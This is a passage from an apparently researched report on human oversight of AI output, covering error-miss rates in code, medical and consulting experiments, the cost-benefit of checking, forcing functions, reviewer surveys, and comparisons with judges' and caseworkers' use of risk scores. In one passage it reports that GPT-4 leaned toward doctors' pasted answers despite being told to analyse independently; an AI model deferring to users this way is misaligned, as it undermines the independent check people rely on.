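Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Lost at C*, a study of 58 students. The students had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C, and a randomly chosen half could use completions from an earlier Codex model. The AI group produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% above the control group's. In the AI group's code, 63% of the bugs were in code the students had written themselves and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted.

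Those shares also don't measure how many errors people missed. If a third of a program came from accepted suggestions, we would expect about a third of the bugs to come from them even if the AI's code were as safe as the students'. Only 58 of the 105 people who signed up for Sandoval and colleagues' study completed code for analysis. If weaker programmers dropped out more often when they had no AI, the control group would look better than it should.

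The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Perry and colleagues found no clear harm on their only task in C, where participants never copied the AI's output directly, partly because the assistant kept answering in other languages. They found harm on tasks such as encryption, where the programmer has to choose a safe method and the code runs just as well with an unsafe one. Sandoval's students also had much longer to find their mistakes. Neither experiment shows whether AI makes code less secure in general.

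In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 developers, all professionals, each did some security tasks with GitHub Copilot and some without. Copilot helped them write code that worked, especially on the harder tasks, but nobody produced a fully secure solution with or without it. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, yet few raised it with Copilot, and many didn't realise that their finished code was insecure. Because everyone failed in both conditions, a pass-or-fail measure can't show whether Copilot made the code more or less secure, but it does show that being a professional wasn't enough to prevent security errors on these tasks.

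Other replications test the tool without a programmer. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites one from 2023 in which the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%. The AI's lower error rate would lead to safer programs only if programmers kept catching about the same share of the flaws.

### How many errors remain in finished work?

If people send whatever they don't correct, and their corrections are right, the number of errors that remain follows from the two rates:

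share of finished outputs that are wrong = AI's error rate × miss rate

Suppose an AI gets 10% of its drafts wrong and people miss 60% of those errors. Then 6% of the finished drafts are wrong. If a better model gets 2% wrong and people miss 80% of those errors, 1.6% of the finished drafts are wrong. As in the earlier example of consultants with a newer model, people miss a larger share of the errors, but fewer errors remain in the finished work.

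Clinicians, like consultants, may become less vigilant as models improve, according to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Biro and colleagues suggest that this may have happened in their experiment, because most of the drafts were sound. But every doctor saw the same mix of drafts, so the experiment couldn't test the idea. If a new model stops making the obvious mistakes, the miss rate will also rise among people who check as carefully as before, because the remaining mistakes will be harder to find.

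A higher miss rate can't cancel out the benefit in this example, because even someone who missed every error would send out only 2% of drafts with an error. Producing more drafts could cancel it out. If the firm produced 1,000 drafts with the old model, 60 would go out with errors. If lower drafting costs led it to produce 4,000 with the new model, 64 would. The calculation also treats all errors alike, although a reply that overlooks ketoacidosis can do far more harm than several outdated sentences about vaccines.

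When the AI gives advice rather than a draft, people can also go wrong by ignoring it, so the sum needs another term:

share of final answers that are wrong = (AI's error rate × share of wrong advice that ends in a wrong answer) + (share of advice that is right × share of right advice that ends in a wrong answer)

For the dermatology questions, the doctors' overall error rate was 12.5% × 66% + 87.5% × 10.4%, or about 17.4%. They gave 61 wrong answers when CORA was wrong and 67 when it was right, so slightly more of their errors came from departing from correct advice. They would have scored 87.5% by always following CORA, about five points better than they did. A hospital that only warned its doctors against over-reliance could therefore easily make their answers worse, though this doesn't make blind trust a sensible policy for real patients.

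### Would people miss as many errors at work?

The planted-error experiments use much higher error rates than a company would tolerate in a tool it relied on. About 22% of the drafted replies were flawed, as were half of the altered recommendations in Pakistan and about half of the chatbot's answers to the reasoning questions. Such rates could make people more suspicious than they would be at work, in which case they would miss a larger share of errors at work than in the experiments. But the researchers chose plausible or important errors, and everyday errors may be easier to spot.

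Harm can be rare when the AI is mostly right. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without a specialised AI. Of the 5,264 diagnoses made with AI, 477 (9.1%) changed from wrong to right and 32 (0.6%) lost accuracy. Twelve (0.2%) met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

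The 0.2% is a share of all diagnoses, not just those where the AI was wrong, so we can't compare it with the 66.6% for patient replies. If the AI had been wrong 250 times, for example, the 12 cases would be about 5% of its errors. The strict definition also seems to leave out errors that the pathologist would have made anyway. Based on the published counts, 428 diagnoses were apparently wrong both with and without AI, and the pathologist may have accepted a wrong suggestion in some of these.

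The tasks were artificial in other ways. A doctor replying to a fictional patient has no earlier appointments to draw on, and her mistakes can't harm anyone. She may work faster than usual, or more carefully because researchers are watching, and it is hard to say which effect is larger. The age of the models matters less here than in most research on AI, because a planted error is wrong whichever model wrote the rest of the text. But newer models' mistakes may come with more persuasive explanations, and the experiments on code depended on the flaws that 2022 models happened to produce.

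Most of these experiments also end when the participant submits her work, but real documents and programs often go through more checks. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, tested AI-drafted summaries of patients' stays on 100 admissions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, residents (doctors in training) edited the AI's summaries less than those written by physicians, but the senior doctors who reviewed the summaries found more inaccuracies in the AI's. An experiment that stopped with the residents would have counted all of those errors as misses, even though the senior doctors caught them.

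If two people check a document independently and each misses 60% of the errors, 36% get past both. Real checks are rarely independent, because two people can miss a subtle error for the same reason, and the second may assume that the first has already looked. Sullivan & Cromwell's citation review missed AI errors that the opposing law firm then found. Automated software tests reliably repeat the checks someone has written, but the participant whose insecure code passed every test hadn't written a security test.

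## What makes workers check AI output?

Checking an AI's draft takes time, and the draft is usually fine. Workers have more reason to check if errors are likely and serious, and if they think they could find them. Experiments and surveys broadly fit this account. In one experiment, professional recruiters spent about 50% longer on each job application when their AI was less accurate. Workers' reports of how much they check are weaker evidence, because people can't report the errors they missed.

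### The checking inequality

A check is worth making if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would find and fix the error, *L* is the loss if the error gets through, and *c* is the cost of the check.

Suppose a consultant has an AI-drafted market analysis that would take 20 minutes to check. One in ten such drafts contains a serious error, she would catch 80% of these errors, and each one that reaches the client requires ten hours of rework. Checking saves an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × 600 = 48 minutes of rework, more than the 20 minutes it takes, so it is worthwhile. If a newer model makes serious errors in only 2% of drafts, checking saves an average of 9.6 minutes and isn't worthwhile.

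A high error rate alone doesn't justify a check. If the consultant knows little about the market and would catch only 20% of the older model's errors, her check saves 12 minutes but takes 20. That doesn't make the draft safe to send, since a colleague who knows the market could still save more time by checking it than the check would take.

Whether a worker checks also depends on who bears the loss from an error. If the consultant would do only one of the ten hours of rework herself, the check saves less than five minutes of her own time, so she may skip a check that her firm would want. People followed fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers when Shaw and Nave paid them for correct answers and gave them immediate feedback, as we would expect if errors cost them more.

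Checking can also do harm, because people sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones. If *f* is the chance that a check spoils a sound draft, the condition becomes:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L*

With the older model, an *f* of 5% adds 27 minutes to the check, which removes almost all of its benefit.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a simple model of the same choice. A recruiter sees the AI's signal about a candidate and can either rely on it or make the effort to find out the truth. She investigates only if her remaining doubt outweighs the effort required. A more accurate AI leaves her with less doubt, so she investigates less often, and in the model her decisions can get worse as a result.

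To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three versions, and told those with AI how accurate theirs was. The recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, and the main results cover the other 32. They earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

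| AI's accuracy | AI's advice followed | Seconds per application | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 | 84.8% |

The figures for recruiters with AI come from adding the estimated effects to the control group's averages.

There is fairly strong evidence that recruiters spent less time when they had the better AI, but they opened about as many sections of each application in every group. The evidence that they made worse decisions is much weaker. If the 75% and 85% versions had the same effect on accuracy, a gap at least as large as the one in the table would appear by chance about half the time. Recruiters with the worse AI scored higher on a second measure, which gave more credit for confident right answers, and the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

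The rates for following advice are also hard to interpret. If "following" meant making the same yes-or-no choice as the AI, the other figures would imply that recruiters rejected about 95% of the 75% version's wrong recommendations. Recruiters who were right only 72% of the time on their own are unlikely to have done that, so we probably can't calculate a miss rate from these rates.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the experiment, because recruiters with the 85% version would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it, about ten percentage points better than they did. He also points out that the descriptions of the two versions differed in more than the percentage. For example, one was described as having performed "very well" and the other "well", so we can't tell which difference recruiters were reacting to. He expects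 the difference in effort to hold up better than the difference in accuracy if the experiment is repeated.

Collins is right about this task. Dell'Acqua assumes in the model that a recruiter who makes the effort always gets the right answer, but recruiters working alone were wrong on more than a quarter of the applications. Recruiters who made more effort could therefore easily overrule more correct recommendations. Recruiters with a nearly perfect AI still made the wrong decision 15% of the time, and the more experienced ones gained less from it (about 11 percentage points, compared with 17 for the others). But the result doesn't apply to the consultants' brand case, where people working alone did much better than those with GPT-4.

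### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Six of the seven authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI tools, although the findings are not favorable to such tools. Participants described 936 tasks they had done with AI and reported thinking critically in 59% of them. For each task, they also rated their confidence in the AI and in themselves from 1 to 5.

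Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of critical thinking. If a worker had a 60% chance of thinking critically, the chance would be about 43% with one more point of confidence in the AI. Each extra point of confidence in doing the task alone was associated with 30% higher odds, and each extra point of confidence in judging the AI's answer with 36% higher odds. General trust in AI had no clear association with critical thinking once the analysis included confidence in the AI on the specific task.

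These are correlations between people's self-reports. Workers may be confident in the AI on tasks it does well, where checking less would be sensible. But misplaced confidence would also lead them to check less, and might help explain why BCG's consultants did no better on the brand case after a prompting overview.

The workers' reasons for not thinking critically match the terms of the inequality quite closely.

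| Reason | Participants who gave it | Term |
|---|---|---|
| They trusted or relied on the AI | 83 | Low *p* |
| They had trouble improving the answer | 72 | Low *d* |
| They had trouble judging the answer | 58 | Low *d* |
| The task was trivial | 55 | Low *L* |
| They had no time | 44 | High *c* |
| It wasn't part of their job | 11 | Low *L* for the worker |

The counts come from free-text answers, so other participants may have had the same reasons without mentioning them. One sales representative had little time to consider the AI's output because they had a daily quota and could lose their job for missing it. A marketing campaign writer left the checking to another part of the team. By contrast, 116 participants said they thought critically to avoid bad outcomes, such as faulty code or suspension from a profession.

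Workers who feel able to judge an answer may still miss its errors. *AI Knows Best* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, tutors were still wrong 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the public.

### Does it help to answer first?

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's gives them something to compare it with. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people stop and think before they accept a suggestion.

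Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such features on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

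| When the AI was wrong about the ingredient | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Any of the three forcing features | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The forcing features clearly helped when the AI was wrong, but participants who had them still did much worse than people without AI. Answering first worked no better than waiting or clicking a button. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with a forcing feature and 56% without one. People with a forcing feature therefore seem to have lost some of the benefit by rejecting good suggestions.

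Later tests with language models are no more encouraging. *To Rely or Not to Rely* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) had all 400 participants answer first, then see advice from GPT-4o that was wrong about half the time. On difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test, people whose answer conflicted with wrong advice switched to it 56% of the time. Bo and colleagues also tried adding three things to the advice: a reminder to verify it, highlighting on words the model was unsure of, and an explanation that only implied the answer.

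The table uses the same measure of sensitivity as before, *d′*, which is zero for someone who can't tell right advice from wrong.

| Logic questions | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first only | 44% | 34% | 0.26 |
| Plus a reminder to verify | 56% | 29% | 0.70 |
| Plus highlighting of uncertain words | 62% | 48% | 0.36 |
| Plus an answer that is only implied | 63% | 42% | 0.53 |

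Highlighting made people more suspicious of all advice, right or wrong. Only the reminder led to a statistically significant improvement in people's choices, and it didn't do so in a second task, where they estimated the number of beans in a jar. Each participant saw only a few questions, and people may well stop noticing a reminder that appears under every answer.

For doctors, answering before seeing the AI's opinion may even have a drawback. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see a customised GPT-4's opinion before or after giving their own.

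| Doctors' diagnostic work | Average score |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 75% |
| Own answer first, then the AI's | 82% |
| AI's answer first | 85% |

The difference between doctors who saw the AI's answer first and those who answered first could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's answer first scored about nine percentage points higher. This makes sense if the AI is usually better than the doctor, as it was here, because doctors may be reluctant to give up a worse answer once they have committed to it. The order also seems to have affected the AI. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat, and judging by the transcripts, GPT-4 seems to have leaned towards those answers even though it was told to analyse the case independently.

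*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most remedies for over-reliance have been designed for choices between right and wrong options. Drafting a document rarely involves such a choice. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to office work in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, and planted an error in three of the five. People who had to identify an assumption behind the plan relied on flawed output least, and those who had to consider what would happen if a key step failed relied on it most, though neither group differed significantly from people with no prompt. Users still found the what-if question more helpful.

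### What workers say about checking

Programmers' own reports suggest that they review most AI-written code without fully understanding it. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies believe that human reviewers can't keep up.

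| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it | 82% |
| Very confident of understanding AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones | 26% |
| Understand the intent of the code but not every detail | 58% |
| Mostly check that the code runs and passes tests | 11% |

The 82% is a share of people, not of code, and some of them were describing their colleagues' habits. It also doesn't measure how carefully anyone reads. In the public projects discussed earlier, most agents' pull requests had no record of human review. Both findings could be accurate, since the projects differ and some reviews may go unrecorded, but the 82% needs support from review records.

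Developers may spend more time on review because they have more code to review, rather than because they check it more closely. Kerner also cites a 2026 survey by the software company BairesDev in which 67% of developers said they spent more time reviewing AI-generated code than a year earlier. But in LeadDev's survey, half of respondents said that the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25%, and 67% said that pull requests had grown. If a team has 25% more pull requests and each is 25% longer, it has 56% more code to review. Developers who spend 30% more time on review would then spend less time on each line.

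Few studies compare what people say about checking with what they do. In METR's trial, developers said they read every line of AI code, but researchers didn't verify this. Doctors who reviewed drafted replies mostly considered the drafts safe to use, yet they missed two-thirds of the flawed ones. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence on the logic questions rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected advice than when they did so correctly.

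Surveys are most useful for learning why people skip checks, and perhaps for tracking changes if the questions stay the same. They are much less useful for measuring how well people check, because a worker who reads every draft may not know that she missed an error, and a worker who wants to appear conscientious has a reason to exaggerate. Definitions also matter. Lee and colleagues counted writing a better prompt as critical thinking, so their 59% isn't the share of AI outputs that people checked.

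### When is it reasonable to accept without a full check?

Many of the workers who skip checks are probably right to do so. One of Lee and colleagues' participants used AI-generated images only as a visual reference, so mistakes in them hardly mattered. When the AI is more accurate than the person, as in the recruiters' task, the person's corrections may also do more harm than good. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, says most of his company's low-risk changes go out without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and engineers who release risky changes without asking for a review lose the freedom to skip review until their record improves.

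The main objection is that workers often can't tell which outputs need checking. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, and BCG's consultants couldn't easily tell that GPT-4 would get the brand case wrong. An average error rate can hide a few very risky tasks. If the newer model in the first example gets 95 of every 100 drafts right and has a 40% error rate on the other five, its overall error rate is still 2%.

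| Policy, per 100 drafts | Time spent checking | Rework avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check none | 0 minutes | 0 minutes | 0 |
| Check all | 2,000 minutes | 960 minutes | Loses 1,040 minutes |
| Check the five risky drafts | 100 minutes | 960 minutes | Saves 860 minutes |

If the consultant can't recognise the risky drafts, her best choice is to check none of them and let two errors through. The objection therefore shows that she or her firm would gain a lot from finding out where the errors are, not that she should check everything.

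Finding out which kinds of draft are risky takes records that many firms don't keep. Only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisation tracked defects that got past review. A consultant could check a random sample of her own drafts, but 100 full checks would take her 33 hours and find only one or two errors, too few to compare one kind of draft with another. A firm could learn more by pooling the results from all its consultants.

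## Do these patterns resemble earlier deference to risk scores?

These patterns only partly resemble earlier deference to risk scores. Judges, caseworkers and doctors received automated advice long before generative AI, and most of them departed from it often. As with generative AI, people were only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad, and their changes helped mainly when they had information that the software lacked. But a person given a score still has to make the decision, whereas a draft already contains much of the work. There are also signs that people came to rely less on scores over time and more on generative AI.

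### How a score reaches the person who decides

A risk score is a statistical model's estimate of how likely an outcome is, given as a number or a category such as "high risk". The models are mostly simple. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges, found that most tools appear to use older statistical methods instead of machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a prominent American tool for bail decisions, combines nine factors, including age and criminal history.

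A bail judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and on what terms. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large American city where the judge receives a report on each defendant. The report gives a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and another for the risk of a new arrest, and recommends release or detention. It also includes details that the algorithm doesn't use, such as a full description of the charges and any concerns from court staff. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes.

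Child-protection staff have to decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Some American agencies give them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records, that estimates how likely the child is to go into foster care. Doctors more often get a warning than a score. Their prescribing software interrupts them if, for example, two drugs might interact dangerously.

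Risk scores are often wrong about individuals. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a score ranks people. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who goes on to reoffend or miss court has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which six pretrial instruments had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, so they would rank about three in ten such pairs in the wrong order.

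A miss rate is hard to define for risk scores, because a "low risk" score can be a reasonable estimate even if the defendant later commits a crime. In contrast, a court case that ChatGPT invented is already false when the lawyer reads about it.

### How much do scores change decisions?

Judges' decisions often match a recommendation they haven't seen. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in randomly chosen cases. The recommendation was either cash bail, which requires a deposit, or a signature bond, which doesn't.

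| | Recommendation unseen | Recommendation seen |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Cash bail imposed when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail imposed when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |

The recommendation's influence is the difference between the two rates of agreement:

effect of seeing the recommendation = 75.5% − 69.9% = 5.6 percentage points

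The 75.5% figure therefore greatly overstates how far the judge deferred to the software. Adherence rates in customer service overstate deference in the same way. The trial covered only one judge, as Grimon and Mills (2025) note in their child protection study, *Better Together?*, so other judges may be easier or harder to sway.

In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges overrode 18% of recommendations, including about 12% of those for release and more than half of those for detention. The recommendations still influenced judges, since release rates dropped by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

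Some of this effect comes from the recommendation itself and not from the information in the score. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in Kentucky, where bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright attributes this to a change in the consequences judges expect from a decision. For instance, a judge who releases a defendant on official advice may expect less blame if the defendant commits another crime.

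Public pressure can also push judges to follow harsher advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards. The rate of misconduct by defendants barely changed, so the judges were not using the algorithm better when they followed it more closely.

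Virginia introduced risk scores into sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, conclude that judges changed their sentencing in response but kept a great deal of discretion. According to their 2019 working paper, offenders who scored just low enough to be recommended for diversion from jail or prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders recommended for diversion, and they seemed to use the scores less over time.

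Spain is the main exception to this pattern of frequent overrides. Its police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a woman's partner or former partner will abuse her again. Officers accept its scores about 95% of the time, according to officials cited in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that a 2014 study found the same rate. Critics who say the police are handing over their judgement to an algorithm may be right, but the 95% rate alone isn't enough to establish this, because officers might have given many of the women the same rating without VioGén.

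At the other extreme, a score may have almost no influence. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues built two similarly accurate models to score applicants to a selective American university. More than 70% of applicants fell in a different tenth of the ranking depending on the model. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. Showing officers the more favourable score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores were far apart. A small effect is unsurprising, because the university intended the scores only as a rough guide to where officers should direct their attention, and the officers also had essays and recommendation letters.

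### Do people notice wrong scores?

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how staff responded to wrong scores in real cases. The county's child-protection hotline began using a risk score in August 2016, but the software miscalculated some inputs, often by recording them as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the actions they had taken.

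The county labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip investigating them. Staff investigated 66% of all cases with this label, and 57% of those that had it only because of the fault. So they overrode 43% of the wrong labels and at most 34% of the correct ones. This gives a sensitivity, or *d′*, of at least 0.24, where zero means that people can't tell correct advice from wrong advice. The volunteers in Shaw and Nave's main chatbot experiment scored 0.62.

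These figures may understate how well staff judged the cases. A correct label didn't always make an investigation the right choice, because staff also had to consider the phone call, recent investigations and the agency's resources. And a family with a wrongly high score might still have needed a visit.

Staff seemed to do much better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the others. What they found when they visited the families also supported these choices. They opened a child-welfare case for more than half of the visited families whose scores had been too low and for 15% of the others.

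But staff can make good decisions about these cases without noticing that the score is wrong. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high and very low ones. If Allegheny's staff did the same, they would have ignored a score of 13, judged the case on the phone call and the records, and so investigated more of the dangerous cases whatever the score was. The "mandatory" labels are a better test of whether people detect errors, because staff could hardly ignore them, and the difference was small for those labels.

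De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff coped with the fault. They could still look up the original records, which were correct. They had learned the job before the score existed, so they knew how to read those records. The software also displayed the score without an explanation. An explanation might have revealed the fault, but it might also have persuaded staff that they didn't need to check the records. Staff who join after a score is already in use may not cope as well.

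In Spain, a judicial review examined 98 cases in which a man had killed a current or former partner whom VioGén had assessed. A New York Times investigation, republished by The Star, found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. We can't calculate a miss rate for the police from this, because the review covered only women who died and the count doesn't show how often the officer had information that should have led to a higher rating.

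### Do overrides make decisions better?

Judges can override a score because they are stricter or more lenient than the algorithm's designers, or because they disagree about who is risky. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of a judge's overrides = misconduct rate among the defendants she released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest-risk

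Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested again. The second rate is hard to estimate because nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the results of more lenient judges.

On average, overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that are poor predictors of risk, such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently by making better use of information it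 didn't have.

In the Dane County trial, by contrast, seeing the PSA's recommendation didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate, but following it automatically would have made them worse. The results conflict partly because the studies used different methods. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%, and many of the PSA's errors involved people who would have behaved well without having to pay. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which removes this kind of difference in strictness. The two courts also used different instruments, and the Wisconsin judge may have been unusually good.

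Some overrides reflect goals that the score leaves out. Virginia's judges were often lenient with young offenders, who have high scores because young people reoffend more. Many judges think young people are less to blame for their crimes. Judges can consider this in sentencing, but not in bail decisions in the city Angelova and colleagues studied. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, which they attribute partly to this leniency. A judge who knowingly makes this choice hasn't missed an error in the score.

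Discretion can also be unfair. Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, according to a summary by De-Arteaga and colleagues.

Child-protection staff seem to have used scores better than most of the bail judges. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in which teams could consult a score when deciding which families to investigate. Teams consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Yet the teams investigated the same share of families as before and didn't investigate more of the children with high scores. The researchers couldn't legally let the algorithm decide alone, but they estimate it would probably have done worse than staff who had the score.

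A second trial also found benefits, though staff seem to have followed the score more directly. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. When supervisors had the score, more of the children at the highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment.

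Caseworkers may have done better than bail judges because they had more to add to the algorithm's score. They knew what the caller had said about the child, which the algorithm didn't use, and in Grimon and Mills's trial they discussed each case in teams of about five. Most of what the bail judges knew came from a short report that also listed the algorithm's inputs. No study has tested this explanation by giving the same people more or less information.

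### Why do doctors dismiss most alerts?

Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts, according to research cited by *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026). Two studies had reviewers judge whether a sample of overrides was appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered drug-interaction warnings in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, and *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covered warnings about drugs that can be risky for patients with weak kidneys.

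| Type of alert | Alerts | Overridden | Sampled overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 24,849 | 60% | 68% of 496 |
| Kidney-related | 4,120 | 78% | 29% of 289 |

Doctors overrode the two kinds of alert at fairly similar rates, but a much larger share of the kidney-related overrides were wrong. If the samples were typical, doctors wrongly dismissed about 19% of all drug-interaction alerts (60% × 32%) and about 55% of all kidney-related ones (78% × 71%). The 19% figure is probably less reliable, because the reviewers sampled only the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Still, a hospital could not have told from its override rate alone whether its problem was modest or serious.

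Doctors have good reason to dismiss many alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 382 alerts and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The share for all alerts is probably higher, because the researchers deliberately chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. A doctor who dismissed every alert in this sample would have been right about 93% of the time but would have missed all 28 relevant ones.

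Clinicians may also pay less attention as they receive more alerts, as Anthropic's testers seemed to do with permission requests. Clinicians who had received 20 or fewer kidney-related alerts overrode an average of 70%, while those who had received more overrode 90.5%. Alert fatigue could explain this, but so could differences between patients. A doctor who treats many people with kidney disease will get more alerts, and some may be about risks she has already considered.

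### Does a score make people work less?

Researchers have rarely measured how a score affects effort in real decisions. Grimon and Mills analysed teams' notes from their discussions and found that access to the score changed what they discussed, apparently drawing more attention to family structure and recent changes in the child's circumstances. They infer that the score saved staff some of the work of searching the family's history, so they could concentrate on the current report. This is plausible, but the notes don't show how hard people thought about what they discussed.

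In a trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues at another agency, a similar score slightly shortened team discussions. Because of its design and disruption from COVID-19, the trial could not show whether children were better or worse off. Shorter discussions could mean that staff were less careful, or that they found the relevant facts sooner.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment outside government, in which Dell'Acqua gave recruiters an AI that predicted a single trait, much as a risk score does. Recruiters spent longer on each application when the AI's predictions were less accurate.

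### Scores and drafts on four tests

The table compares the evidence on scores and alerts with the results for generative AI from earlier sections. A blank cell means none of these studies measured that item.

| Test | Risk scores | Medication alerts | Generative suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often do people follow the advice? | Ben-Michael and colleagues: 75.5% of bail recommendations, but 69.9% when the judge hadn't seen them | *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*: 40% of drug-interaction alerts | Dohmke and colleagues: about 30% of code completions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues: 38% of support suggestions |
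| Do they tell right from wrong advice? | De-Arteaga and colleagues: staff followed 57% of wrong "mandatory" labels and 66% of all such labels | | Shaw and Nave: volunteers followed 80% of wrong answers and 93% of right ones |
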